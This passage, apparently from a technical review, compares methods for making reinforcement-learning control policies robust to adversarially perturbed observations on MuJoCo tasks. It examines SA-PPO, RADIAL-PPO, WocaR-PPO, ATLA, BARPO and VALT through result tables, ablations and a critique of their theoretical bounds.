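| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 / −2,580 | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,076 / 1,544 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

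WocaR-PPO had the highest worst attacked return on all four tasks, but it still lost between 29% and 43% of its natural return. RADIAL-PPO did better than SA-PPO on every task, though only slightly on HalfCheetah. RADIAL-PPO also looked much more robust under MAD than under the learned attacks. On Walker2d, it scored 4,494 under MAD and 1,395 under PA-AD.

The reported policies are middling performers from 30 training runs per method, which is better evidence than a single best run. Liang and colleagues say that WocaR-PPO and plain PPO both used an LSTM, a network with memory, but elsewhere they describe plain PPO's network as fully connected. A policy with memory can compare the current reading with earlier ones, so if only some of the policies had memory, part of the gain may come from the network and not from the loss.

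The training costs were modest:

| Method | Hopper: hours | Hopper: million steps | Ant: hours | Ant: million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3.0 | 2.0 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3.2 | 4.0 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2.3 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 7.5 |

Methods that train the policy together with a learned attacker took more than five hours on Hopper and more than twelve on Ant. WocaR-PPO was faster than SA-PPO, which is surprising because WocaR-PPO trains an additional network. The choice of solver for the smoothness penalty may explain this, but it is unclear which solver WocaR-PPO used, since the published algorithm uses SGLD while convex relaxation appears in the list of settings.

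When Liang and colleagues trained RADIAL-PPO for only 2 million steps, its natural return on Walker2d fell from 5,251 to 2,143 and its worst return under attack fell from 1,395 to 1,078. Much of its natural performance on that task therefore depended on longer training.

Removing the importance weights from WocaR-PPO reduced its robustness on all four tasks, and adding the same weights to SA-PPO made it more robust. This is good evidence for the objection to plain smoothness, because the weights change nothing except where the penalty applies. Removing the smoothness penalty altogether also reduced robustness, but the policy still did better under attack than those trained together with a learned attacker, so the remaining benefit seems to come from the worst-case value.

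The Walker2d robot's behaviour fits this explanation. Under the WocaR-PPO policy, it learned to walk with its body lowered, which plausibly gives it more room for error before it falls. A smoothness penalty cannot directly favour a gait for leaving more room for error.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

Policies trained for the worst case can earn less reward when they are not attacked. Liang and colleagues tried 40 values of λ and found that raising the worst return under attack lowered the natural return. At their chosen settings, the loss was fairly small. WocaR-PPO's natural return was 15% lower than plain PPO's on HalfCheetah, 7% lower on Walker2d and 2% lower on Ant, but 14% higher on Hopper.

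In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) call worst-case objectives extremely conservative and propose minimising regret instead. They define regret as a policy's value without an attack minus its value under attack.

This definition does not by itself make training less cautious. Suppose policy X is worth 100 without an attack and 60 under the worst one, and policy Y is worth 70 and 65. Maximising the worst case selects Y, and so does minimising regret, which is 5 for Y and 40 for X. A policy that ignores its observations has no regret, even if it earns almost nothing. In other fields, regret usually means the shortfall from the best available choice, which would count Y's low value without an attack against it.

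Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that regret can be conservative. In a version of their method based on Q-learning, they maximise value minus β times regret, where β is a weight. With exact regret this can be rewritten as

(1 − β) × value without an attack + β × value under attack

With β = 0.5, X scores 80 and Y scores 67.5, so training selects X. At β = 1, the objective is the worst-case value. WocaR-PPO also combines natural and worst-case value, so the two approaches differ less in principle than the word "regret" suggests. How cautious each one is depends largely on how much weight it gives the worst-case value.

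In practice the methods differ because exact regret is too expensive to compute. Belaire and colleagues approximate it by adding up, over all future steps, the discounted value of

reward of the action in the observed state − lowest reward of the same action in any state within the budget

Suppose a car's sensor shows a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. Keeping its speed gives a reward of 1 if the reading is right and −10 if the true gap is slightly smaller, so this step adds 11 to the regret. Slowing down gives 0.8 in both cases and adds nothing. Minimising the summed regret trains the car to leave more room. The approximation needs neither attacked trajectories nor an estimate of the attacker's long-term plan, but it misses errors that don't affect the immediate reward but greatly reduce later rewards.

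Belaire and colleagues define an advantage for RAD-PPO, their PPO version, that is positive when an action has less regret than average. On Hopper, minimising regret alone would reward falling early, because every step adds zero or more to the regret and the sum stops when the robot falls. The objective must therefore include something else, presumably return, since they built RAD-PPO into the WocaR code.

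### The evidence for regret

On a simulated motorway, an attacker perturbed the observation only at selected moments. Without an attack, all the methods scored about 22.

| Method | Attempts that changed the action | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 5% | 4.2 |
| WocaR | 12% | 6.6 |
| RAD-PPO | 10% | 18.0 |
| RAD-CHT | 60% | 20.1 |

RAD-CHT is a variant that trains against a series of increasingly strategic attackers. The attacks changed its actions far more often than they changed RADIAL's, yet it lost very little reward, presumably because it avoided situations where one wrong action causes a crash.

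The sample is small, though, with six to eight attempted attacks for each method. RADIAL and WocaR ran on DQN, a Q-learning algorithm, in this test, so they differ from RAD-PPO in both the learning algorithm and the defence. In another test on the same motorway, with a learned attacker, plain PPO scored 13.6, RADIAL 2.4 and WocaR 6.2. Some of RAD-PPO's lead may therefore come from PPO itself.

All the methods used PPO on the MuJoCo tasks. Belaire and colleagues applied MAD with ε = 0.15 throughout, which is twice the usual budget for Hopper and three times the usual budget for Walker2d. Each cell again shows the natural return and the return under attack.

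| Task | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO | RAD-PPO | RAD-CHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,737 / 2,401 | 3,136 / 1,510 | 3,473 / 2,783 | 3,506 / 2,910 |
| Walker2d | 5,251 / 3,895 | 4,594 / 3,928 | 4,743 / 3,922 | 4,790 / 4,228 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,724 / 4,008 | 3,993 / 3,530 | 4,426 / 4,240 | 4,230 / 4,180 |

RAD-PPO did better under attack than RADIAL-PPO on Hopper and HalfCheetah and about equally well on Walker2d. Its natural return was lower on all three, even though the method is meant to be less cautious. RADIAL-PPO's figures are almost identical to those Oikarinen and colleagues published, so they probably did not come from new training runs. WocaR-PPO's natural return on HalfCheetah was 3,993 here but 6,032 in the original paper, so this version may have been poorly tuned.

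Belaire and colleagues report that RAD-PPO needs less than 40% of the training steps required by a leading method that trains with a learned attacker. They tabulate MuJoCo returns under random noise, MAD and another gradient-based attack, but not under robust Sarsa, SA-RL or PA-AD.

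## Training on perturbed observations

SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO collect their training data with true observations and account for false ones in the loss. Alternatively, a program can alter the observation within the budget at each training step, so that the policy learns while acting on false observations. If a false reading makes Hopper stumble, the reward falls, and PPO makes that response to that reading less likely. This method needs no penalty term or weight λ, but what the policy learns depends on how the program picks the false observations.

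### Random noise

The simplest choice is random noise. For a linear policy trained with a squared error, independent noise of variance v on every reading adds, on average,

v × sum of (weight)²

to the loss. This is weight decay, with λ equal to the variance, which is 0.0019 for uniform noise within Hopper's budget of 0.075. Training with noise then has the same bias as weight decay, towards protection against independent errors and not against an adversary.

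PPO's loss and network are more complicated, so the formula is only a rough guide for Hopper. Random noise also rarely resembles an attack. Suppose one combination of signs for the 11 errors does the most harm. Noise produces that combination about once in 2,048 steps, or once per round of training data. It produces it twice in a row only about once in four million steps, so the policy gets almost no practice at withstanding a sustained attack.

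### A fixed gradient attack

A gradient-based attack produces such errors far more often. Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained PPO with an attack on half of the steps. On Hopper, the resulting policy had a return of only 174 with true observations, against 3,168 for plain PPO, so it fell almost at once.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on the critic attack, and this time the robots learned to move. But the policies' lowest returns under attack were below plain PPO's on Hopper (291 against 636) and Walker2d (733 against 1,086), though somewhat higher on Ant and HalfCheetah. A likely reason for the lower returns is that the critic attack is weak, so the policy trains on errors that a stronger attack would not produce.

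### An adversary that learns with the policy

The same 2021 paper introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which replaces the fixed attack with an SA-RL adversary. ATLA runs the policy against the current adversary and updates the policy with PPO. It then holds the policy fixed, runs the pair again and updates the adversary, also with PPO. It repeats these two steps until training ends. The policy update uses the perturbed observations the policy received, because using the true ones gave worse results.

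Zhang and colleagues also gave some policies a memory, because several true states can produce the same false reading and earlier readings help to tell them apart. On the small grid where an adversary had repeatedly driven an agent into a trap, a planning program found a controller with eight internal states that earned nearly the full reward. The program computed this controller against one fixed adversary, so a new adversary might defeat it. On the MuJoCo tasks, the policies used an LSTM as their memory.

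They trained 21 policies per method and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell shows the natural return and then the worst attacked return:

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
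| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Training against the adversary alone helped on every task, though on Ant it only raised the worst attacked return to about zero. Memory alone did little, but combining it with ATLA added about 1,000 points on Walker2d and between 250 and 700 on the other tasks.

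The smoothness penalty then added about 3,050 points on Ant, 2,320 on HalfCheetah and 550 on Hopper, but almost nothing on Walker2d. On Ant and HalfCheetah, SA-PPO had a higher worst attacked return than ATLA with memory, although it used neither an adversary nor memory. Much of the robustness that later papers credit to ATLA on these two tasks therefore depends on the penalty.

The table has no row for training with memory and the penalty but no adversary, so it can't show how much the adversary contributes to the full method. ATLA also trained for 5 million steps on the first three tasks, compared with 2 million for plain PPO, and used a larger entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues say that longer training does not change plain PPO's returns under strong attacks.

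Alternating training didn't protect policies from new attackers of the same kind either. The ATLA policy for Hopper scored 2,329 under robust Sarsa but 976 under a freshly trained SA-RL attacker. The policy had been trained only against the adversaries that existed at each stage, whereas the test attacker could adapt to the finished policy. Progress was also uneven, with the full method's return on Hopper under robust Sarsa falling from 3,181 after 80% of training to 2,244 at the end.

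### Later tests of ATLA

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* comes closest to supplying the missing row. It compares PPO with the smoothness penalty against ATLA with the same penalty, using networks with memory where the published code offers them. Adding the adversary raised the lowest return under attack from 2,839 to 3,504 on HalfCheetah and from 1,528 to 1,806 on Hopper. On Ant, that return fell from 3,196 to 2,408, even though ATLA trained for 20 million steps and PPO with the penalty alone trained for 10 million.

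On Walker2d, ATLA without the penalty scored 2,359, while the penalty without an adversary scored only 281. The second score depends heavily on the attacker. The policy trained with the penalty had a return of 4,101 against an SA-RL attacker that learned with PPO, but 293 against one that learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), another reinforcement-learning algorithm. If the test had used only PPO attackers, the penalty without an adversary would have ranked above ATLA without the penalty.

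PA-ATLA-PPO uses the PA-AD attacker instead of SA-RL. In the same tests, it did better than ATLA on Ant (2,700 against 2,408) but worse on HalfCheetah (3,235 against 3,504) and Hopper (1,020 against 1,806). This fits PA-AD's design, which should help most when there are many readings to perturb. But each figure comes from one policy over 20 episodes, so the smaller differences could easily change with another training run.

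### What worst-case training costs

ATLA without memory lowered the natural return by 14% to 30%. Li and colleagues found larger losses in December 2025, when they trained PPO to maximise its return under an approximation of the strongest adversary. They call this adversarially robust policy optimisation. Each cell again shows the natural return and the worst attacked return:

| Task | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | Change in natural return | Break-even share of attacked episodes |
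|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | −32% | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | −55% | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | −72% | 74% |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | −68% | 44% |

The last column, calculated from the returns, shows the share of episodes an attacker would have to disturb before worst-case training gave the higher average return. On HalfCheetah, this is about three in four. Someone who worries more about a single bad failure than about a slow robot might still choose worst-case training even if attackers disturbed far fewer episodes.

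### The explanation from stationary points

In their intrinsic SA-MDP, Li and colleagues assume that no allowed false observation changes the best action. Under this assumption, ordinary and worst-case training have the same best policy, so the lost return must come from how training searches for that policy.

Policy-gradient methods climb towards a stationary point, where no small change to the network's weights improves the objective. Li and colleagues prove that worst-case training approaches one:

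average squared gradient ≤ 4σ√(ΔL/N) + 2H²e/μ

N is the number of updates, σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, and Δ is the gap between the initial and the best worst-case value. L and H measure how quickly the gradients change, e is the error in finding the strongest adversary, and μ is a minimum curvature. Training four times as long halves the first term, but the second term shrinks only if the adversary improves.

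The theorem assumes that the sampled objective curves upwards by at least μ in every direction the attacker can move the observation. Even a linear Gaussian policy for Hopper breaks this assumption. The policy turns 11 readings into three torques, so at least eight independent directions of error leave the torques unchanged, and the objective is flat along them. Even if the assumption held, ordinary training also approaches a stationary point at the same rate, and the theorem doesn't establish how good either point is.

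The explanation for the lost return is that the strongest adversary adds poor stationary points. A policy's worst-case return is never above its natural return, but the gap is small for a steady policy and large for a fragile one. Suppose training can improve a gait only by passing through an unsteady stage (the numbers are invented):

| Gait | Natural return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Slow shuffle | 1,000 | 900 |
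| Unsteady walk | 2,000 | 300 |
| Steady walk | 4,000 | 3,500 |

Ordinary training improves at each stage, but worst-case training stops at the shuffle because the next stage would lower its score by 600 points. The steady walk is nevertheless better than the shuffle on both measures.

Li and colleagues show this effect in a task with two states and two actions, where about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor stationary point under worst-case training. They also prove that a task exists in which a single policy connects otherwise separate parts of the set of robust policies. Training that stays within the set must pass through that policy to get from one part to another. These results show that such traps can exist, but not how common they are on Hopper, where a network with thousands of weights gives training many more ways to avoid them.

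### How well the four tasks support it

The explanation predicts the lower natural returns on all four tasks, but other causes would produce them too. The experiments use the ordinary perturbation budget, and some false observations within it may change the best torque. If they do, a better search could not remove the conflict between robustness and natural return.

Another possible cause is that the policy adapts to perturbed observations and might handle true ones badly because it rarely sees them in training. On Hopper, the policy from worst-case training earned an average return of 3,156 under the critic attack but only 2,101 with true observations. Each average covers 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of under 600, so the gap of over 1,000 points is unlikely to be due to chance. A trap would explain a low return in general, but not why the policy earns more with perturbed observations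 than with true ones.

ATLA's smaller losses in natural return are harder to interpret. Its adversary gets only one update per turn and is probably weaker than the one Li and colleagues approximate, which fits their claim that training against the strongest adversary causes the losses. But ATLA also differs in its entropy bonus and training length. A more direct test would start worst-case training from a policy that already walks well. If the losses occur because training gets stuck before reaching a good policy, the natural return should fall much less.

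### BARPO's weaker adversary

To avoid traps, Li and colleagues train against a different adversary in bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation (BARPO). BARPO uses the MAD attack, which maximises the KL divergence, and searches for the false observation with SGLD, as SA-PPO does. SA-PPO then penalises the divergence, whereas BARPO has the policy act on the false observation and maximises the resulting reward. BARPO therefore does not penalise a large change of torque if it does not reduce the reward.

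BARPO is called bilevel because the search for the false observation is an optimisation inside another optimisation, the training of the policy. It would be ordinary training if the search always chose the true state, and worst-case training if the search minimised the return.

Li and colleagues justify the KL divergence with a theorem about an adversary that lowers the policy's value by n gradient steps:

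lost value ≥ 2d/(F × n) × KL divergence + a remainder of order KL^(3/2)

Each step size must be at most 1/(m + d), where d is any positive number and m is the largest curvature of the value as the observation changes within the budget. F is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information, which here measures how sharply the action distribution changes with the observation. The KL divergence must be much smaller than 1.

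The earlier policy with one input, a slope of 20 and a spread of 0.5 has F = (20/0.5)² = 1,600. Suppose the value falls linearly by 10 per unit of observation error, so m = 0. One gradient step of size 0.001 moves the observation by 0.01, which lowers the value by 0.1 and gives a KL divergence of 0.08. With d = 1,000, the main term of the bound is 2,000/1,600 × 0.08 = 0.1, which equals the fall in value.

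The theorem gives less support to BARPO than Li and colleagues suggest. It covers an adversary that follows the gradient of the value, and for that adversary a large change in the action distribution implies a large loss, but BARPO's adversary follows the gradient of the divergence. Like any MAD attack, it can choose a large harmless change of torque over a smaller harmful one without contradicting the theorem. The condition on the divergence also excludes very fragile policies. With the full budget of 0.05, the one-input policy already has a divergence of 2.0.

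### Ablations with and without ordinary PPO

The complete version of BARPO adds the ordinary PPO loss to the training objective, which Li and colleagues call guidance. They tested both adversaries with and without it, which separates the two changes. The table rounds all returns to the nearest ten, and some of them come from the percentages that Li and colleagues report:

| Task | Strongest adversary | Strongest adversary + ordinary loss | BARPO without guidance | BARPO |
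|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,100 / 1,000 | 3,700 / 1,130 | 3,680 / 1,040 | 3,680 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 2,100 / 1,270 | 4,210 / 2,500 | 4,270 / 3,470 | 4,730 / 2,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,410 / 1,080 | 5,000 / 1,090 | 3,610 / 3,330 | 4,840 / 3,180 |
| Ant | 1,710 / 1,650 | 5,390 / 1,190 | 3,640 / 2,650 | 5,020 / 2,830 |

Without guidance, BARPO's adversary raised the natural return by 75% to 156%. It also raised the worst attacked return, by 4% on Hopper, 173% on Walker2d and 209% on HalfCheetah. Training against a weaker adversary therefore gave better protection against the strongest attacks, presumably because the robot first learned to move well.

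The results in the second column weaken the case that traps explain the low natural returns. Adding the ordinary loss to worst-case training raised HalfCheetah's natural return from 1,410 to about 5,000, the level of plain PPO, and had much the same effect on the other tasks. Raising natural returns therefore doesn't require a different adversary, only some training on true observations. Adaptation to distorted observations would explain this improvement at least as well as a trap would, although the ordinary loss might also help training escape a trap.

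BARPO's advantage is clearest under attack. With the ordinary loss in both methods, its worst attacked return was about three times as high as the other method's on HalfCheetah and more than twice as high on Ant, but only 19% higher on Hopper and 8% higher on Walker2d. Guidance raised BARPO's natural return on Walker2d but lowered its worst attacked return there from about 3,470 to 2,700.

### Fewer simulator steps with VALT

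ATLA needs extra environment steps to train its adversary. Unlike PPO, off-policy algorithms such as SAC store old steps and reuse them, but an adversary can't simply learn from old steps because the policy it attacked has since changed.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* proposes virtual alternative training (VALT) to get round this. The adversary gains exactly what the policy loses, so the adversary's value is the policy's value under attack with the sign reversed, and one critic can serve both. The adversary then draws the false observation ŝ from the budget with a probability proportional to

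exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α)

where V(s, ŝ) is the value of being in state s and acting on ŝ. If two false observations have values of 10 and 8, the more harmful one has a probability of almost 1 at α = 0.1, 0.88 at α = 1 and 0.55 at α = 10. A small α gives the strongest adversary, and a large one gives random noise.

VALT-SOFT trains a network to draw observations in this way. VALT-EPS approximates the distribution by mixing uniform noise with the worst observation that a gradient search finds. In the table below, M stands for million simulator steps, and the other figures are the worst returns under attack. All the SAC methods used the same number of steps as VALT.

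| Task | ATLA-PPO | VALT steps | Plain SAC | SAC with smoothness penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,806 (10M) | 0.5M | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,212 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 2,359 (10M) | 1.5M | 337 | 5,180 | 3,442 | 4,981 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,504 (10M) | 1M | −51 | 2,026 | 4,647 | 3,584 |
| Ant | 2,408 (20M) | 3M | −1,953 | 68 | 1,487 | 2,757 |

VALT needed 85% to 95% fewer simulator steps than ATLA-PPO, though computing time may fall by less because searching for false observations adds work to each update. The reduction in steps comes from SAC, and so does some of the robustness. On Hopper, plain SAC had a worst return under attack of 2,979 with no defence. On Walker2d, SAC with the smoothness penalty did better than either version of VALT. VALT itself helped most clearly on HalfCheetah and Ant, but on Ant even VALT-SOFT scored below PPO with the smoothness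 penalty, which reached 3,196.

VALT-SOFT also failed on Ant when the policy collected all its data under attack, because its value estimates became too pessimistic. An even mix of true and perturbed observations generally worked well.

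## Comparing and combining the penalties, and setting their weight

Papers that introduce a penalty usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they use different attackers and different ways of choosing which policy to report. Two groups have since retrained SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO. In December 2025, Li and colleagues retrained them as baselines for BARPO, which trains on the false observations that most change the action. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues retrained them to test combinations of penalties and a way of adjusting the penalty weight λ during training. Neither test is neutral, because each group was also promoting its own method.

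### The median of 17 policies

Li and colleagues trained 17 policies per method on each task. They attacked all of them with random noise, the critic attack, MAD and robust Sarsa, and picked the policy with median results. Only then did they train SA-RL and PA-AD attackers against it, because these attacks are expensive. Each cell shows the natural return and the worst attacked return:

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
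|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Every defence beat plain PPO under attack on every task. BARPO's lowest return under attack was higher than any other method's on every task, though on Hopper it beat SA-PPO's by only 54 points. None of the three older methods consistently beat the other two.

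Li and colleagues argue that BARPO's lead is statistically significant because the gaps are often larger than the standard deviations. But those standard deviations measure only the variation between episodes of a single policy, not between training runs. A policy's score can also depend on a single attack. On Walker2d, the SA-PPO policy scored 2,775 under robust Sarsa and 3,356 under SA-RL, but only 997 under PA-AD.

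They also trained policies for Humanoid, which has 348-number observations, but did not use the learned SA-RL and PA-AD attacks there. The Robust Sarsa attack reduced plain PPO's return from 5,227 to 910, SA-PPO's from 6,315 to 5,889 and BARPO's from 6,615 to 6,031. BARPO's lead over SA-PPO under attack is small on this task, and a learned attacker might lower both scores substantially.

### Selected policies and 2,328 attackers

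Andam and colleagues searched for the best policy each method could produce and tested it against 2,328 attackers. They left out Ant, plain PPO and BARPO. They also split WocaR-PPO into its worst-case value term and its smoothness penalty, which Liang and colleagues had used together:

| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
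| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + smoothness | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR value term | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR value term + smoothness | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |

Adding a smoothness penalty to either RADIAL or the WocaR value term raised the lowest return under attack on all three tasks. The gain was about 3,430 to 4,260 points on Walker2d but only 195 and 555 on Hopper.

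### Why the two tests disagree

The name "WocaR" means different things in the two tests. Li and colleagues' version includes a smoothness penalty, so its score of 1,064 on Walker2d should be compared with 4,444, not 185. The absolute disagreement is then larger, but the results no longer suggest that WocaR-PPO simply collapsed in the later test.

The choice of policy probably explains much of the remaining gap. Li and colleagues report the median run, whereas Andam and colleagues report the best policy from a search over at least 24 combinations of settings for the smoothness penalty and at least 36 for WocaR, with three random seeds each. Choosing the best policy should raise scores most on tasks where training runs vary widely. The selected policies scored 1.9 to 3 times as high as the median ones on HalfCheetah, but 20 to 157 points lower on Hopper, perhaps because 2,328 attackers are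 harder to withstand. No method in either test exceeded 1,500 on Hopper under attack, although Liang and colleagues originally reported 2,390 for WocaR-PPO.

Variation between training runs also casts doubt on some older results. Li and colleagues trained RADIAL-PPO with the official code for the full 4 million steps, yet its median policy on Walker2d had a natural return of 2,531, less than half the 5,251 that Oikarinen and colleagues published. Andam and colleagues trained every method for 2 million steps, which may have lowered RADIAL's scores in their test, but longer training evidently doesn't guarantee the published score.

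The two groups also average scores differently. Li and colleagues use the ordinary mean, while Andam and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which leaves out extreme episodes. The smoothness penalty's score of 401 on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 2,097, so some episodes must have scored far higher. If five out of six episodes scored 400 and the sixth scored 6,000, the interquartile mean would be 400, the standard deviation about 2,090 and the ordinary mean about 1,330. The score of 401 may therefore be compatible with the 997 that Li and colleagues measured.

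The interquartile mean may also hide failures of the best method on Walker2d. That method, which adjusts λ during training, had an interquartile mean of 4,849 under robust Sarsa, with a standard deviation of 2,002. A robot that fell early and scored 300 in a quarter of its episodes, and scored 4,849 in the rest, would have almost the same interquartile mean and standard deviation, but its ordinary mean would be 3,712. The share of early falls would be more useful than either average.

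### A second penalty or just a stronger one

On Walker2d, the smoothness penalty alone scored 401 and RADIAL alone scored 543, but together they scored 3,977. This could be because each penalty does something the other doesn't, as the large gain seems to strongly suggest, or, more simply, because the policy needed a stronger penalty of any kind.

Andam and colleagues tried smoothness weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, whereas Zhang and colleagues had tried weights of up to 1. They also picked candidates by natural return before testing them under attack, which favours weak penalties. The smoothness policy they selected fits this pattern, as its natural return was 6,129, well above the 4,875 of the median SA-PPO policy in Li and colleagues' test. Andam and colleagues' results for RaC-SA support the simpler explanation more directly. RaC-SA uses only the smoothness penalty but sets its weight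 differently, and it scored 3,866 on Walker2d, so most of the gain there was possible without a second kind of penalty.

Adding RADIAL or the WocaR value term to the smoothness penalty gained almost nothing on Hopper, where smoothness alone scored 1,129 and the two combinations scored 1,054 and 1,151. On HalfCheetah, the same additions raised the score by 818 and 601 points.

Surprisingly, the WocaR value term alone gave almost no robustness in Andam and colleagues' experiments, whereas WocaR-PPO without the smoothness penalty was still fairly robust in Liang and colleagues' experiments. Andam and colleagues' stronger attacks may explain part of the difference. Their selection by natural return may also have contributed, because the options included a weight of 0.1 on the value term and the selected policies had very high natural returns on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

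### The bound for WocaR with smoothness

Andam and colleagues explain the success of combinations with new bounds on the gap between a policy's return with true observations and its return under the worst attack. Let G be this gap in discounted return and D the average total variation distance between the action distributions at the true and the worst false observations. Let K be the corrected constant, 2M/(1 − γ)², where M is the largest absolute reward. The smoothness bound is then

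G ≤ K × D

and the bound for WocaR is

G ≤ −W/(1 − γ) + 2K × D

where W is the average worst-case advantage of the actions that the policy takes without an attack. The worst-case advantage compares one action with the policy's attacked behaviour, on the assumption that the attack continues afterwards. A WocaR loss makes W large and a smoothness penalty makes D small, so the bound appears to justify using both.

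It does not, because W/(1 − γ) is exactly G. When the robot runs an episode without an attack, the worst-case advantage at each step is the reward, plus γ times the worst-case value of the next state, minus the worst-case value of the present one. When these advantages are summed with the usual discounts, the worst-case value of every later state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The sum is therefore the unattacked return minus the worst-case value of the starting state, which is the gap G. This is a case of the performance-difference identity, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002.

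The WocaR bound is therefore

G ≤ −G + 2K × D

Adding G to both sides and halving gives G ≤ K × D, the smoothness bound. The two inequalities are equivalent, so the new one contains no information about the worst-case value term. In their appendix, Andam and colleagues prove the version for recorded data by reversing these steps. They double the smoothness bound and subtract the gap from both sides, then rewrite the subtracted gap as an average worst-case advantage.

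Minimising the right-hand side would even favour a larger gap, because a loss of 100 under attack enters it as −100 and a loss of 10 as −10. In practice, WocaR training avoids this problem by holding the worst-case critic fixed during each update and making actions with good worst-case values more likely. That may well help, but the inequality does not show that it does.

### What remains of the explanation

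Another of their theorems gives a better reason to combine the two. It compares the worst-case return of the new policy with that of the old one:

improvement ≥ W′/(1 − γ) − K′ × D − γK′ × D′

W′ is the average worst-case advantage of the new policy's actions, measured against the old policy's attacked behaviour. D measures the new policy's response to false observations, and D′ measures the new policy's distance from the old one. K′ is 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest worst-case advantage.

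WocaR includes a smoothness penalty because its loss uses the probability of the recorded action at the true observation. Training on this loss can teach the robot to choose a safer foot torque when the reading is right, but an attacked robot acts on a false reading. The safer choice carries over only if the two readings produce similar torques, which the smoothness penalty encourages. RADIAL differs because its loss already uses probabilities under false observations.

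*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* makes a related distinction between a network that reacts sharply to small errors and a task in which some choices are dangerous whenever observations are unreliable. The route beside the bomb, described earlier, is such a choice. A smoothness penalty addresses the sharp reactions and a worst-case value addresses the choice of route, so using both makes sense even without these inequalities.

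### The bound for RADIAL with smoothness

The bound for RADIAL contains a useful estimate of the gap:

G ≤ −B/(1 − γ) + L × D

B is the average advantage of the actions the attack induces, and L is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest absolute advantage. If false readings lead to torques that are on average 0.5 worse than the policy's usual behaviour, B is −0.5 and the advantage term is 50 at γ = 0.99.

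The advantage term would equal the gap exactly, by the performance-difference identity, if it were averaged over the states the attacked robot visits, but it is averaged over the states the unattacked robot visits. These two sets of states are nearly the same when the attack is weak, so the estimate is accurate to first order, and the smoothness term L × D accounts for the remaining error.

The trap from the section on lost return shows the strengths and weaknesses of all three bounds. Suppose false observations cause a wrong action with probability 0.001 at each step, so D is 0.001. In the trap, one wrong action changes the reward from 1 to −1 permanently. In a milder version, the reward is −1 for one step and then returns to 1.

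| | Recovers after one step | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| True loss | 0.2 | 18.2 |
| Smoothness bound | 20 | 20 |
| RADIAL bound: advantage term | 0.2 | 20 |
| RADIAL bound: smoothness term | 39.6 | 3,960 |
| WocaR bound | 39.8 | 21.8 |

The smoothness bound can't distinguish between the two cases. RADIAL's advantage term distinguishes them well, which is a good argument for RADIAL's loss. The WocaR bound ranks them in the wrong order, with a higher value for the harmless case.

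The complete RADIAL bound is nevertheless looser than the smoothness bound in both cases. Its advantage term is at most (1 − γ)/γ times its smoothness term, or about 1% at γ = 0.99, because an average advantage can't be larger than the largest advantage times twice the distance. Using the bound's own weights would therefore mean training almost entirely on smoothness. The bound gives a reason to include both terms, but in practice their relative weight is still chosen by search.

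### Finding a fixed weight by trial

Li and colleagues show how much depends on the choice of a fixed λ. For BARPO, λ multiplies the loss on false observations, which they add to the ordinary PPO loss:

| Task | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,151 / 959 | 3,684 / 1,340 | 3,636 / 1,083 |
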